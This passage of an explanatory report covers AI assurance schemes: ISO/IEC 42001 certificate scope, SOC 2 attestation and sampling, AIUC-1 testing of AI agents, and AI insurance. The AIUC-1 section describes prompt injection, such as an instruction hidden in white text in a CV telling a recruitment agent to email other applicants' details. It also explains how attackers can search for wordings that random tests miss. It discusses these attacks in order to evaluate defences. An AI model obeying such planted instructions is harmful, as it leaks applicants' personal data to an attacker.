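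National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules. They assess a certifier's auditor qualifications, certification processes and management systems, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026). Italy's Accredia accredited Bureau Veritas for ISO/IEC 42001, and the American body ANAB accredited Schellman. In January 2026, BSI became the first certifier that the UK's UKAS accredited under its scheme for this standard. Certified companies have to let accreditation assessors watch an audit.

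Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work, so an American customer can rely on a certificate issued under Italian accreditation. Two international organisations, IAF for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories, ran the arrangements for this until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced them on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The new body's arrangement covers the fields that the old ones recognised, according to *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body. UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" and advises using the old IAF and ILAC marks until the new one is ready, so a recent certificate can legitimately carry an IAF mark.

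A certifier without accreditation can still issue a certificate that looks much the same. To tell them apart, a buyer can take these steps:

- Find the certifier's name on the certificate, and any accreditation symbol. The symbol is optional, so its absence doesn't settle the matter.
- Look up the certifier with the accreditation body, and check that its accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may have accreditation for ISO 9001 and none for AI.
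- Check that the accreditation body belongs to the international arrangement and that its recognition extends to this kind of certificate.
- Ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 obliges certifiers to answer, except in rare cases such as a security concern.

The date of a certificate also matters. BSI had certified KPMG Australia by July 2025, six months before UKAS accredited BSI for this standard. Another country's accreditation body may have covered that work, which a buyer could check with BSI. AWS's first certificate, from November 2024, was accredited but predated the AI-specific rules for certifiers by eight months.

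### A valid certificate can leave out the riskiest system

CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. Google's certification covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. The first AWS certificate covered four named services, and AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers customers to the current certificate for the list. A buyer who knows only that OpenAI or Anthropic has a certificate doesn't know which of its systems the auditors examined.

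The scope should also state the company's role. Manimbo and Sigman explain that a certificate has an explicit scope, which specifies whether the company develops, provides or uses AI, what the AI is for, and which systems and components are covered. For example, a law firm could hold a valid certificate for using a chatbot that another company built.

The standard lets the company set the boundary of its management system after considering its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties. The CV-screening company might sell three AI systems. One drafts job adverts, one schedules interviews, and one ranks applicants and rejects the bottom 70%. The company could seek certification for only the advert writer and the scheduler, which a team of eight runs from a separate office. Under the standard's definitions, "organization" could then mean that team alone, and "top management" the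 person in charge of it. If the team did careful work and passed the audit, the certificate would correctly name both products.

An employer sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the company's website and buys the ranking tool, but the certifier has never examined how the company manages that tool. Employers put 500,000 applications through it every year, so it rejects 350,000 of them. The company could even have tried to include the tool, found that the company would then fail the audit, and narrowed the certificate's scope until it passed.

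Several rules make this harder. Auditors must report whether the scope is appropriate, and the certificate must describe the scope unambiguously. The company must not suggest that the certificate covers activities outside the scope, or that the certifier has approved a product. If it does, the certifier can demand a correction, withdraw the certificate or make the misuse public. But a company can easily defend the word "certified" alone at the foot of a web page as accurate, and the certifier might not check the website until the next surveillance audit. Certifiers also have little reason to antagonize the clients who pay them.

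A company may choose a narrow scope for a good reason, such as starting with one simple product to learn how certification works. It can apply to add others later, and the certifier can handle the request during a surveillance visit. The buyer should therefore check that the certificate lists the product for sale and, if it doesn't, ask when the company plans to add it. The certificate must also give the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so the buyer can ask for that document and see which controls the company left out.

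### The standard sets no threshold for the model

A more basic objection, even when the scope names the right product, is that the standard certifies a process and sets no minimum for how a model behaves. One of the Annex A controls requires the company to define how it will test a system and what criteria it will use. The accompanying guidance mentions acceptable error rates but gives no figures, so the company could choose its own accuracy measure and target and test against those.

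The company can also change the target. Suppose its own criterion is the one from the earlier contract, which requires the tool to recommend women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and a new version reaches only 72%. The guidance calls for reconsidering or managing the deficiencies, and the performance requirements are among the things to reconsider. The company could remove the feature that causes the gap, or it could lower the criterion to 70%, record its reasons and have the responsible manager approve the change. An auditor might question whether the change fits the company's AI policy and impact assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical minimum that would rule it out.

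Defenders can reply that no single number would suit every use. An error rate that is harmless in a tool that drafts adverts could be lethal in one that reads medical scans, and the standard has to cover both. A test result applies only to the version tested, but a company with a working management system will test the next version too. The duty to assess effects on individuals and societies also makes it harder for a company to consider only its own losses. If the company ignores its own criteria, the auditors can record a nonconformity, and the certifier can refuse or suspend the certificate.

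This is a good argument for having a management system, but a weak one for relying on the certificate alone. As with a NIST attestation, the buyer still has to ask how strict the company's criteria are and see the test results. DNV says it certifies "process governance", which is a more accurate description than "trust mark". A law or contract can set the numerical threshold that the standard does not. The EU AI Act sets its own duties for high-risk systems and has a separate quality-management standard, EN 18286. According to the ISO/IEC text, CEN, the European standards body, adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard in March 2026. CEPA stresses, however, that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are not interchangeable.

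### Did older certificates go with better results?

The defence also depends on companies with certified management systems getting better results. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so the best evidence comes from its predecessors, which are used to certify processes in much the same way.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001-certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The certified companies were much less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at the certified companies. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. Matching can't fully rule out that well-run companies are more likely both to seek certification and to survive.

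Growth might also come from the certificate itself rather than from better work. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King tested this in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), using eleven years of data on American factories. Factories grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. These results fit Spence's theory of signals and suggest that a certificate can be worth paying for even if it changes little inside the company and does little for people whose applications its AI tool rejects.

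ISO 14001, the environmental standard, offers a closer parallel because it concerns harm to outsiders and sets no limit on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 facilities that the US government regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. This is the best evidence that a process standard can reduce harm without setting limits of its own.

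Those facilities, however, were already subject to the Clean Air Act. They had to meet legal limits, satisfy inspectors and report emissions, so managers knew what their systems had to achieve and researchers could see whether they had achieved it. Many AI systems have no comparable limit, and there is no public register of wrongly rejected job applicants. The result probably applies best to uses of AI where a law or a customer has set a numerical target and somebody outside the company measures performance against it.

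ISO/IEC 27001 is the closest standard to ISO/IEC 42001 in subject matter, but studies of it have often measured outcomes other than security. *Information security and value creation* (Matteo Podrecca, Giovanna Culot and colleagues, 2022) found that certified companies listed in the United States improved their profitability and labour productivity, which doesn't show that they suffered fewer data breaches. A useful study of ISO/IEC 42001 would have to compare error rates or harm to the people affected, before and after certification, at certified companies and at similar uncertified ones. It would also have to count only the systems named on the certificates.

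## SOC 2 and other attestation reports by accountants

An accountant's report can run to a hundred pages and list which safeguards the accountant tested, how, and which ones failed, whereas a certificate for an AI management system can fit on one page and gives no test results. The best-known format for software suppliers is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and only licensed CPAs can issue a report.

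### From management's claim to an accountant's opinion

In the usual engagement, management measures something against criteria and signs a written assertion about the result. The accountant then gathers evidence and gives an opinion, either on the assertion or on the facts behind it. The accountant must be independent of the company making the assertion and of whoever commissioned the work, as MNCPA, Minnesota's society of CPAs, explains.

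The CV-screening company's management might assert that, from January to June, a second engineer approved every change to the ranking model before release. The accountant gets a list of the changes, checks that it is complete, picks a sample and looks for an approval of each change dated before its release. If the evidence supports the assertion, the accountant signs an opinion that the assertion is fairly stated in all material respects. The phrase "in all material respects" allows for errors too small to change a reader's decision.

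American standards also allow a direct examination, in which the accountant measures the subject matter and management makes no claim about the result. This would suit a company that has kept its approval records but never counted them.

In either case, the criteria must be precise enough for two competent accountants with the same evidence to reach much the same conclusion. The 80% criterion from the employer's contract would qualify.

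Examinations give reasonable assurance, reviews give limited assurance, and both end in a conclusion by the accountant. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the findings without an opinion. The table applies all three types of engagement to the company's earlier claim that a person looked at every rejection the tool proposed.

| Engagement | What the accountant does | What a clean result lets a reader conclude |
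|---|---|---|
| Examination | Samples rejections, inspects the log and tests whether staff could have altered it | The claim is very probably right, apart from immaterial errors |
| Review | Questions the manager and compares monthly totals | Limited work turned up nothing materially wrong |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Compares 40 rejections from March with the log, as the client asked | The log had an entry for those 40 |

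With agreed-upon procedures, the reader has to decide whether the accountant checked the right things, such as 40 rejections from March. Under the older American standard, PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the parties who would use the report had to agree to the steps and take responsibility for whether they were sufficient. An outsider who finds the report on a website had no part in that agreement. American standards still count this work as attestation, according to CAMICO, which insures accounting firms. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise that a CPA "attested" to something even though no CPA gave an opinion on it.

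Outside the United States, many accountants work under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, describes the standard as principles-based and suited to a broad range of subjects. It covers reasonable and limited assurance, while a separate standard covers agreed-upon procedures. ISAE 3000 sets out how accountants should gather evidence and report, but it contains no criteria for security or AI, so a reader of an ISAE 3000 report still has to find out which criteria the accountant used.

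EY (2018) noted that the American standard-setters had deliberately kept the requirement to ask management for a written assertion, which ISAE 3000 did not always impose. The American standards later narrowed this difference by adding direct examinations, which Linford & Co's *SSAE-21* describes.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

A SOC 2 report is the product of an examination against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory and has 33 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Volume II · SOC 2*, and the company chooses whether to add any of the others.

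The criteria are broad. One requires the company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software and data in a way that meets its objectives. The company sets those objectives, largely through what it promises customers, and designs its own controls to meet them. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion to suggest what the controls might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that controls need not cover every point if they meet the criterion as a whole. Two companies can therefore both get clean opinions even if one has much stricter safeguards. However, readers of a Type 2 report can see what the safeguards were, unlike readers of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

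A SOC 2 report contains the accountant's opinion, management's assertion and management's description of the system. The accountant checks the description, but management chooses which system to describe and can leave out the riskiest one, as it can with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Vaidya warns that a wrong description makes the opinion misleading even if every control passes.

A Type 1 report covers a single date. The accountant concludes that the description is fair and that the controls would meet the criteria if they worked as designed. The company might have introduced its approval rule on 29 June, received a Type 1 report as of 30 June and dropped the rule in July.

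In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The report includes a table of the tests and their results. A new company may reasonably start with Type 1 because it has no records to sample yet, but a buyer should expect Type 2 the following year.

### Clean opinions with failures in them

If a control fails in one of the cases tested, the accountant lists an exception. Suppose two of 25 sampled model changes lacked a second approval. The accountant checks whether another control dealt with the same risk, such as software that blocks any release without a passing test. If one did, the accountant can still give an unqualified, or clean, opinion. The exception then appears only in the table of results, perhaps 70 pages after the opinion.

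If no other control made up for the failure, the company has not met the criterion, and the accountant gives a qualified opinion, which is favourable except for the matter described. If the failures are serious and widespread enough to make the report as a whole unfavourable, the accountant gives an adverse opinion. An accountant who lacks the evidence to form an opinion issues a disclaimer.

A qualified report isn't always a reason to reject a supplier. The auditor might have qualified it because the company was late to remove former employees' accounts, a process it has since automated. A rival's clean report, meanwhile, might not cover the product being sold.

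Customers are responsible for some of the safeguards. For example, an employer that uses the CV-screening tool has to close a recruiter's account when the recruiter leaves. SOC 2 reports list such duties as "complementary user entity controls". The company's own controls may meet the criteria only if customers carry out these duties, and the accountant doesn't check whether they do.

Subcontractors may run some of the controls a company relies on. Under the inclusive method, the accountant tests those controls too. Under the carve-out method, the report leaves them out and lists what the company expects the subcontractor to do. The difference matters for AI products built on another company's model. Suppose a CV-screening tool sends every CV to a supplier's language model. With a carve-out, the accountant may have tested how the company sends the CVs and records the scores, but not who at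 the supplier can read the CVs or replace the model. The buyer also needs a report from the supplier that covers the same service and roughly the same months.

### What a clean sample can prove

Accountants rarely inspect every record. If a control fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the probability of finding no failures in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and it is lower still for higher failure rates. Statisticians therefore say that a sample of 59 with no failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. This is the smallest sample that does so, since the probability for 58 cases is 5.1%.

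| Sampled items, all clean | Chance of such a sample if 5% of cases fail | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 28% | 11.3% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 299 | Almost nil | 1.0% |

If the accountant finds one failure, they would need a sample of 93 to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

The formula assumes a random sample from a long list. A clean sample from a short list is stronger evidence. If only 100 changes took place and five lacked approval, the chance that a sample of 59 would miss all five is about 1%. But if the accountant picks cases by judgement, the formula gives no confidence level. Reports usually give the sample size only for controls with exceptions, so a reader may have to ask for it to do this calculation for a clean control.

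A sample with no failures is evidence only about the control tested and the list the sample came from. Suppose the CV-screening company's ticketing system lists 600 model changes, and the accountant samples 59 and finds a second approval for each. Engineers also made 60 changes directly on the server, with no ticket and no approval. Even if every ticketed change was approved, the true failure rate is 60 in 660, or about 9%, and checking all 600 tickets would not have revealed any of the 60 failures. A careful accountant therefore compares the list with another source, such as the server's log.

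The approvals might also be worthless if the second engineer clicks "approve" without opening the bias test. Or the engineers might do everything properly and still release a model that wrongly rejects 6% of suitable applicants. The 59 tickets can't be used to estimate that rate, because they record changes to the model, not decisions about people. To limit how many rejections could be wrong, somebody would have to define "wrong" and sample the rejections themselves. If all 59 rejections in a sample were correct, that would support 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all rejections were wrong. With 350,000 rejections a year, there could still be more than 17,000 mistakes.

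### What SOC 2 covers of an AI product

SOC 2 can cover a good deal of what surrounds a model. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends building AI risks into the existing criteria, which already deal with how a company assesses risks and supervises staff. The website State of AI quotes guidance from Linford & Co, which says auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around AI but not on its output. For the CV-screening tool, the division might look like this:

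| Subject | What the accountant could test | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' data | Who can open the CVs, and when staff delete them | Whether the company had the right to train a model on them |
| Bias | Whether staff ran the bias test before each release | Whether the results were fair |
| Wrong outputs | Whether staff checked a sample of rankings each month | How often the rankings were wrong |
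| Harmful outputs | Whether staff reviewed complaints about the tool on time | How much harm applicants suffered without complaining |

A security breach at an AI company can hurt thousands of people, so the middle column is worth having. For example, an employer that sends applicants' addresses and work histories to a start-up has good reason to ask who can read that data.

The processing integrity category concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It does not necessarily fill the gaps in the last column, because the accountant again measures accuracy against the company's own objectives. If the company has promised only to score every CV within ten seconds, the accountant can confirm that it did so without checking whether the scores made sense. The company can also leave the category out.

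Linford & Co's distinction is reasonable for SOC 2 but too strict as a general rule about accountants. An accountant could examine a claim that, on 10,000 named applications, the tool recommended women at 90% of the rate for men, because anyone with the data can recalculate the figure. The accountant might need to hire a statistician, and the opinion would apply only to that version of the model and those applications. Companies can also commission a "SOC 2+" report, in which the accountant adds further criteria to the standard ones. If a customer demanded it, one of these could be a limit on the difference between the recommendation rates for men and women. *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025) covers both types of report.

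AI also complicates the testing of ordinary controls. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, tells accountants to consider AI that operates a company's controls as well as AI in the product. If an AI agent takes over the second engineer's job, the log may show that it reviewed all 600 changes, but the number of approvals doesn't establish whether it would refuse a bad change. The accountant has to find that out another way, for instance by submitting a few bad ones.

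### The AICPA's proposals of 2026

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017. In 2022 the AICPA revised the points of focus but did not change the criteria themselves (EY, 2022). In October 2026 it proposed a larger revision, which would merge overlapping criteria, drop some and add others. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), the draft's new points of focus cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (feeding a model instructions that make it misbehave), data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decisions.

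The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the revision, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them early. Schellman stresses that the criteria could still change.

These additions would probably help buyers less than it may seem. If points of focus keep their present status, a company could get a clean opinion without a separate control for each one. "Model monitoring" might mean a daily test for biased rankings at one company and an alarm for server crashes at another. But the draft would give accountants a reason to ask about data poisoning at companies where nobody had thought of it, and buyers could ask why a report contains no control for it.

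On 17 November the AICPA proposed a second update, to the description criteria, which govern what management must disclose about its system. The one-sentence summary in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) does not mention AI, but the full draft might. This draft could matter more to AI buyers than the longer one. If it required management to name every model in the service, its supplier and the date of its last major change, it would be harder to leave the riskiest part of the service out of the report.

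The AICPA is also revising the attestation standards that accountants follow. It issued drafts in February and March 2026 and took comments until 30 June, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* (2026) gives a proposed effective date of 15 June 2029 for the February draft. The compliance vendor Bright Defense, in *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, expects accountants to check more closely whether the company's evidence is complete and reliable, which might catch more problems like the 60 changes without tickets. Separately, the AICPA is piloting an assurance product for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, according to Journal of Accountancy.

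### How to read an attestation report

KPMG advises security chiefs to examine a supplier's SOC 2 report rather than just confirm that it exists. Some suppliers send only a badge or a summary, and neither is enough for the checks below. The full report is normally confidential, so a buyer may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read it.

- Find out whether the engagement was an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures. For SOC 2, check whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2.
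- Read the opinion for the words "except for", "adverse" or "disclaimer", and then read the exceptions even if the opinion is clean.
- Look for the product and its model in the system description. If the report describes only the hosting platform, the accountant may not have examined anything specific to the AI.
- See which of the five categories the report covers. A report on security alone gives no assurance on accuracy or privacy.
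- Compare the period with today's date. Suppliers often cover the gap with a bridge letter saying that nothing material has changed, but management writes that letter, as Vaidya notes, and no accountant has tested it.
- List the carved-out subcontractors, above all any supplier of the model, and ask for their reports.
- Give the list of customer controls to whoever will run the tool, since the supplier's safeguards may depend on them.
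- Check that the tests fit this company. Some firms issue reports that are identical apart from the client's logo, according to a Schellman director quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*.
- Ask separately for error rates and bias results, with the version of the model and the data behind them.

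## Certifying AI agents by repeated testing, and the link to insurance

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor or a SOC 2 accountant can do their work properly without trying out the AI product. That matters more when the product is an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening files, sending emails or making payments. Suppose the CV-screening company starts selling an agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and books their interviews. A candidate could hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the agent to email back every other applicant's details. The direct way to find out whether the agent is vulnerable to this trick, called prompt injection, is to try it on the agent.

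AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires such tests for certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC attached them to its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

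| Area | One of the requirements | A question about the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another | Can one employer see another's applicants? |
| Security | Have third parties test resistance to hostile inputs | Does the agent obey instructions hidden in a CV? |
| Safety | Prevent harmful outputs, including bias and deception | Does it treat some groups of candidates worse? |
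| Reliability | Restrict unsafe use of tools | Can it cancel interviews without permission? |
| Accountability | Assign someone to approve important changes | Who approved the latest model? |
| Society | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction | Could a user turn it to hacking? |

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, risks specific to the product, hallucinations (false statements that the agent presents as fact) and unsafe use of tools. In two examples from Fieldguide, a certified vendor of audit software, a tester hides a malicious instruction in a PDF that a client uploads, or asks the agent to summarise a document it should not be able to open.

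A company can meet other requirements with documents alone. In the society area, for example, it must "implement or document" its guardrails. Flagging high-risk outputs for human review is optional, though an employer might expect a certified recruitment agent to do it. None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so a buyer has to look in the audit report for the testers' criteria.

### Who audits, who tests and who issues the certificate

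The company first chooses which agent to certify. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company has wide discretion over the scope, including which tools and data flows it covers. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company can leave out its riskiest product.

The next steps usually take four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's team looks for gaps in the company's safeguards, helps close them and then tests the agent. An outside auditor examines the rest of the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. Under the ISO/IEC rules described earlier, a certifier could not sell consulting on AI management to a client and then certify the result.

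Schellman was the first accredited auditor. BSI, the British standards body, performs only the audit of operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November 2026. Sensiba says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, which is more than a company must show to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But AIUC itself accredits these auditors, without the backing of an independent accreditation body such as UKAS.

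One certified product, an internal platform at KPMG, went through more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026). The finance-software company BlackLine received its AIUC-1 certification later, in November (Bramwell, 2026).

### Failed tests and quarterly retests

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. Before AIUC issues the certificate, the company being certified can fix problems that testers find, so a certified agent may have failed some tests at first. That is no reason to distrust the agent if the testers checked the fixes.

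The consequences of failing a later retest are less clear. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC has not published a procedure or a grace period for correcting the fault. Mindgard, which sells security testing, believes a failure puts the certificate at risk. An employer can't tell whether AIUC would suspend the certificate the next day or give the company a month to fix the agent. The employer's contract could at least require the company to report a failed retest within, say, five days. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

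### A clean run means less against an attacker

The sampling formula from the previous section works for ordinary mistakes. If a tester draws 900 applications at random from the agent's normal work and the agent handles them all correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than one in 300 such applications.

Attackers, however, search for the cases where the agent fails. Suppose one in 10,000 ways of wording a hidden instruction makes the agent hand over other applicants' details. If testers try 900 wordings at random, there is a 91% chance that none of them works and the agent gets a perfect score. An attacker whose software tries 30,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it against every employer that runs the same agent, succeeding nearly every time. An attacker who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts.

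The number of tests can also be misleading. AIUC-1's library has more than 5,000 scenarios, but Mindgard says many are variations on the same attack, such as the same instruction in another language. And if a company fixes every failure, then retakes the same tests and passes, the result mainly shows that it fixed those particular weaknesses.

Human testers can adapt as an attacker would, for instance by leading the agent through several steps that each look harmless. If two skilled testers with full knowledge of the agent's tools spent ten days trying to get at applicants' data and failed, a buyer would learn more from that than from a count of scripted prompts.

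Limits on what the agent can do are even more valuable because they can work even after an attack succeeds. AIUC-1's controls include caps on the rate or value of an agent's transactions. If the recruitment agent can open only 20 applications an hour, and the attacker can't change that limit, a break-in lasting an hour exposes at most 20 applicants. Without a limit, it could expose all 500,000 who apply in a year.

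### A new model can void the result

A test result applies to the configuration tested. A hidden instruction that failed on the old model might work on its replacement, even if the new model is better at judging CVs. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board lists changes that should lead a financial institution to reassess an agent, including a new model version, changed developer instructions, new tools or permissions, and new data sources. A new threat can also make reassessment necessary, even when the agent has not changed.

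Under AIUC-1, the company documents which changes need formal review and tests those changes internally before release. It might decide that its supplier's routine model updates don't need review. Suppose AIUC retests the recruitment agent on 1 March, the supplier replaces the model on 10 March, and the next retest is on 1 June. For 83 days, employers would use an agent that no outside tester had examined with its new model. That is still much better than waiting for an annual audit, but a buyer should ask which model version the testers used and whether the agent still runs on it.

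AIUC also updates the standard quarterly, and the January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents. Two certificates issued a few months apart may therefore rest on different criteria.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, the AICPA announced an assurance offering with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests, according to Avani Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm does both kinds of work, so she has an interest in the offering's success.

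A thief could get applicants' data by stealing an engineer's password or by tricking the agent. In the SOC 2 half, an accountant examines the company's controls, such as who can log in to the servers and whether staff close the accounts of people who leave. For AIUC-1, testers try to trick the agent, and an auditor checks the safeguards around it. Fin says AIUC-1 deliberately avoids duplicating SOC 2, so a company that buys only one leaves one of these routes largely unexamined.

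The two halves still have to cover the same product, including any outside supplier that receives applicants' data. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers the past several months, while each round of agent testing applies to the version in use at the time.

### Other schemes that publish their criteria

In its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors of AI applications to look for records of attacks staged by independent specialists and to check for an independent audit at least every 12 months. It also calls for audits after significant changes. The auditor can rely on tests that someone else has done, so the buyer needs to find out who did them and which attacks they tried.

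Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has published examples of tests built around a single product. In one, *Verify AI* (2025), a testing firm examined an insurer's public chatbot on road safety. The testers generated questions from the chatbot's knowledge base to measure its accuracy, added questions from outside sources, and ran automated attacks. Tests like these fit the product better than a standard test library does, but their results are harder to compare with those of another chatbot.

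UMass Chan Medical School runs a laboratory that assesses clinical AI, and it publishes rules for what happens after testers find a fault. The applicant can fix the problem, ask for more tests and correct factual errors in the draft report, but can't change the criteria or control the clinical ratings. AIUC could publish similar rules for failed retests.

### How insurance could reward testing

AIUC's chief executive compares certification to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which earn drivers better insurance rates (Fortune, 2025). The insurance covers losses from hallucinations, data leaks, defamatory outputs and faulty actions, among other things. According to whyyoushouldjoin's promotional profile, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, safer systems get better terms, and riskier ones need fixes before they qualify.

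Suppose an uncertified agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a £1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay £20,000 a year on average, and charges £30,000 to cover its expenses and profit. If the safeguards needed for certification halve the risk, the insurer can charge £15,000. The company saves £15,000 a year, which covers at least part of the cost of the audit and tests.

The insurer also has a reason to insist on honest tests. If it covers 100 certified agents at £15,000 each, it collects £1.5 million and expects to pay £1 million in claims. If the tests were lax and the risk is still 2%, it should expect to pay £2 million and lose £500,000 before expenses. An ordinary certifier that passes a bad product may damage its reputation, but it doesn't automatically owe anything to the people who lose money.

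Exclusions can increase demand for this kind of cover. AIUC staff told the podcast Security & GRC Decoded that insurers are beginning to exclude AI-related risks. AIUC has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative to the policies it describes as inadequate. Suppose an employer requires the recruitment company to carry £5 million of liability insurance, and the company's insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal. The company must then buy separate cover or risk losing the customer. If the new insurer accepts only certified agents, the company has to get certified even if the employer has never heard of AIUC-1.

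### Too few losses to set a reliable price

Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, so they can estimate how much a safety feature reduces claims. AIUC's staff acknowledge that historical loss data becomes obsolete as AI models change.

The small number of insured agents makes this worse. If 100 agents each have a 2% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer has a 13% chance of seeing no claims that year. If the risk is 1%, the chance is 37%. A year without claims therefore isn't strong evidence that certification halved the risk. The insurer would need 149 agents to go a year without a claim before it could be 95% confident that the risk was below 2%, and by then many of them might run on different models.

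Tests can partly make up for missing claims data by showing how often an agent fails, but they don't show what each failure will cost. One wrong email might cause mild embarrassment or a £3 million lawsuit. To learn whether certified agents cause smaller losses, an insurer would also need claims from similar uncertified agents, which it may not have if it refused to cover them.

These calculations also assume that agents fail independently. If 40 of the 100 insured agents use the same model, one newly discovered attack could produce 40 claims of £1 million each in a week, a total of £40 million against £1.5 million in premiums. AIUC wants financial institutions and regulators to monitor how many businesses depend on the same model. It also warns that relying on only a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

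### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating business, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. If its tests fail too many applicants, AIUC could lose customers for both certificates and insurance.

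AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast with one of the founders, call this "skin in the game". But according to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the cover, sets the price and earns commission, while a partner insurer is liable for the claims. Some of the commission may depend on keeping claims low.

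Suppose AIUC earned a 20% commission on the £1.5 million in premiums, plus a £50,000 bonus if claims stayed low. If lax testing led to £2 million in claims, the partner would lose £800,000 after paying the commission. AIUC would lose its bonus but keep its £300,000 commission. The partner could then end the arrangement, which would probably worry AIUC more than losing the bonus. AIUC therefore has an incentive to test honestly, but a weaker one than an insurer paying the claims itself would have, and much of it depends on how closely the partner watches the testing.

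The incentive also covers only some of the harm. Companies can get certified without buying insurance, and AIUC then earns certification revenue without having to pay claims. Even when an agent is insured, an applicant it wrongly rejects may never discover the mistake, so nobody makes a claim. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says that certificates should inform an institution's judgement, not replace it. It could answer more of the criticism by publishing how many agents fail their first tests, how many fail retests, and how often certified agents lead to claims.

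## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

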